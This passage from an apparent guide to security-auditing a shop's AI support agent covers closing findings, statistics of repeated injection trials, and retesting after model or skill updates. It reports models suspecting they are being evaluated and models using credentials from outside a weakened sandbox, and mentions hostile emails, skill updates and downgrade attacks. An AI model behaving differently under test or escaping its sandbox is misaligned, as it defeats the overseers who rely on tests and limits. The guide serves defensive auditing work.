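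Fixes that work separately may conflict when they are all turned on. Suppose the new order lookup verifies a customer by having the agent email a code to the address on her account, while the mail tool lets the agent write only to the address a request came from. A customer who writes from her work address instead of the one on her account is locked out, even though each fix passed its own test. The shop could have the login system send the code, so that the agent's mail tool keeps its strict rule.

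A limit that passes all of this comes close to what AIVSS requires before it counts a protection as strong.

Test results may also predict live behaviour less well than they used to. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The recipient check doesn't depend on what the model suspects. The shop can use plausible names and order numbers to make its test mail look real, and keep counting refused recipients after the release.

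The tester should also log which model answered each run. When Fable's safeguards block a request as high-risk cybersecurity work, Anthropic serves a response from Opus 4.8 instead. A hostile test email that resembles a hacking request could trigger this, and the tester would then be measuring the wrong model.

### Four ways to close a finding

| State | What the record needs | Example from the shop |
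|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A test with a definite answer, passed alone and together with the other repairs | F4, once the database rejects the old key |
| Reduced | The attacks, model version, number of runs, successes and upper bound | F1b |
| Accepted | The person who accepted it, the reason and an end date | F2, for 90 days |
| Not reproducible | The versions tried, the number of runs and what differed from the original | A hostile email that worked once on a model the vendor has withdrawn |

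Owners are most tempted to mark a finding "fixed" when it is only "reduced". A "reduced" entry for F1b might read "0 successes in 299 runs of the original email, success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this model version only". The agent's owner then has to accept the remaining risk by name, as with F2. Accepting it for F1b is easier to justify once F1a and F5 have passed their tests.

A finding marked "not reproducible" may still be real. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a short series of tests can miss it. To call the finding a false positive, the auditor has to show what blocks the attack. If nobody can, the finding keeps its original evidence and severity, and the tester retries the attack when something relevant changes.

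### What reopens an audit

A closed finding describes the agent on the day of the test. It can become out of date if the agent is later updated, or if its owner doesn't install updates. OWASP calls this risk "update drift" and cites 12,812 installations of the OpenClaw agent that attackers could still have exploited because the owners hadn't updated them.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
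|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every measured success rate | Repeated trials and ordinary tasks |
| New tool or wider permission | The list of paths to harm | Path tracing, direct calls and interaction runs |
| New or older version of a skill | The review of its files | Review of the differences and the hash check |
| Change to content that a skill links to | The review of its instructions | Reading of the new content |
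| End of an acceptance, or a change to its conditions | The reason for accepting the risk | The rating and the decision |

New models arrive often. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Gray Swan's tracker has reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon dated 17 and 18 November. A new version can behave very differently from the last. Help Net Security reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

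Those changes were for the better, but an owner can't count on that. CAISI found that resistance to hijacking didn't consistently rise with a model's capability, so a more capable model may be easier to hijack. The owner should also retest after moving to a cheaper model, since attacks that failed before may now succeed. If the shop's program always requests the vendor's newest version, the model can change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it, so the program should request an exact version until the shop chooses a new one.

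As long as the code and permissions stay the same, the shop doesn't need to repeat the tests of the mail tool and the refund limit for a new model. It has to repeat only the trials for F1b and the ordinary tasks, which is a practical advantage of repairs in ordinary code.

For skills, OWASP recommends a "freeze" mode in which nothing updates while a live agent is running. Otherwise, OpenClaw can load a changed skill without a restart, so a hostile update takes effect at once. Reverting to an older version should also reopen the audit. OWASP describes attacks that force a downgrade to a version with a known flaw, and that version might have passed review before anyone discovered the flaw.

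Changes to a page the skill reads are easy to overlook because they don't change the skill's own hash. The shop copied its remote layout rules into the skill's folder, so it can rely on the folder's hash. If it had kept the rules remote, it would have needed to hash the downloaded text as well and stop the report whenever that text changed.

Waiting for a public warning can be too slow. OWASP notes that months passed between the fix for the Claude Code flaws and their public disclosure, and in that time users had no way of knowing the risk of staying on an old version. OWASP also advises rescanning installed skills as scanners improve, even if the skills haven't changed.

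Most of these changes require repeating a few tests rather than doing a new audit. To know which tests to repeat, the shop needs an inventory that lists each skill's version, hash and last check date, as OWASP recommends. The inventory should also list who installed each skill. OWASP describes skills that keep running with a developer's credentials after the developer has left the company, so a departure is another reason to check the inventory.
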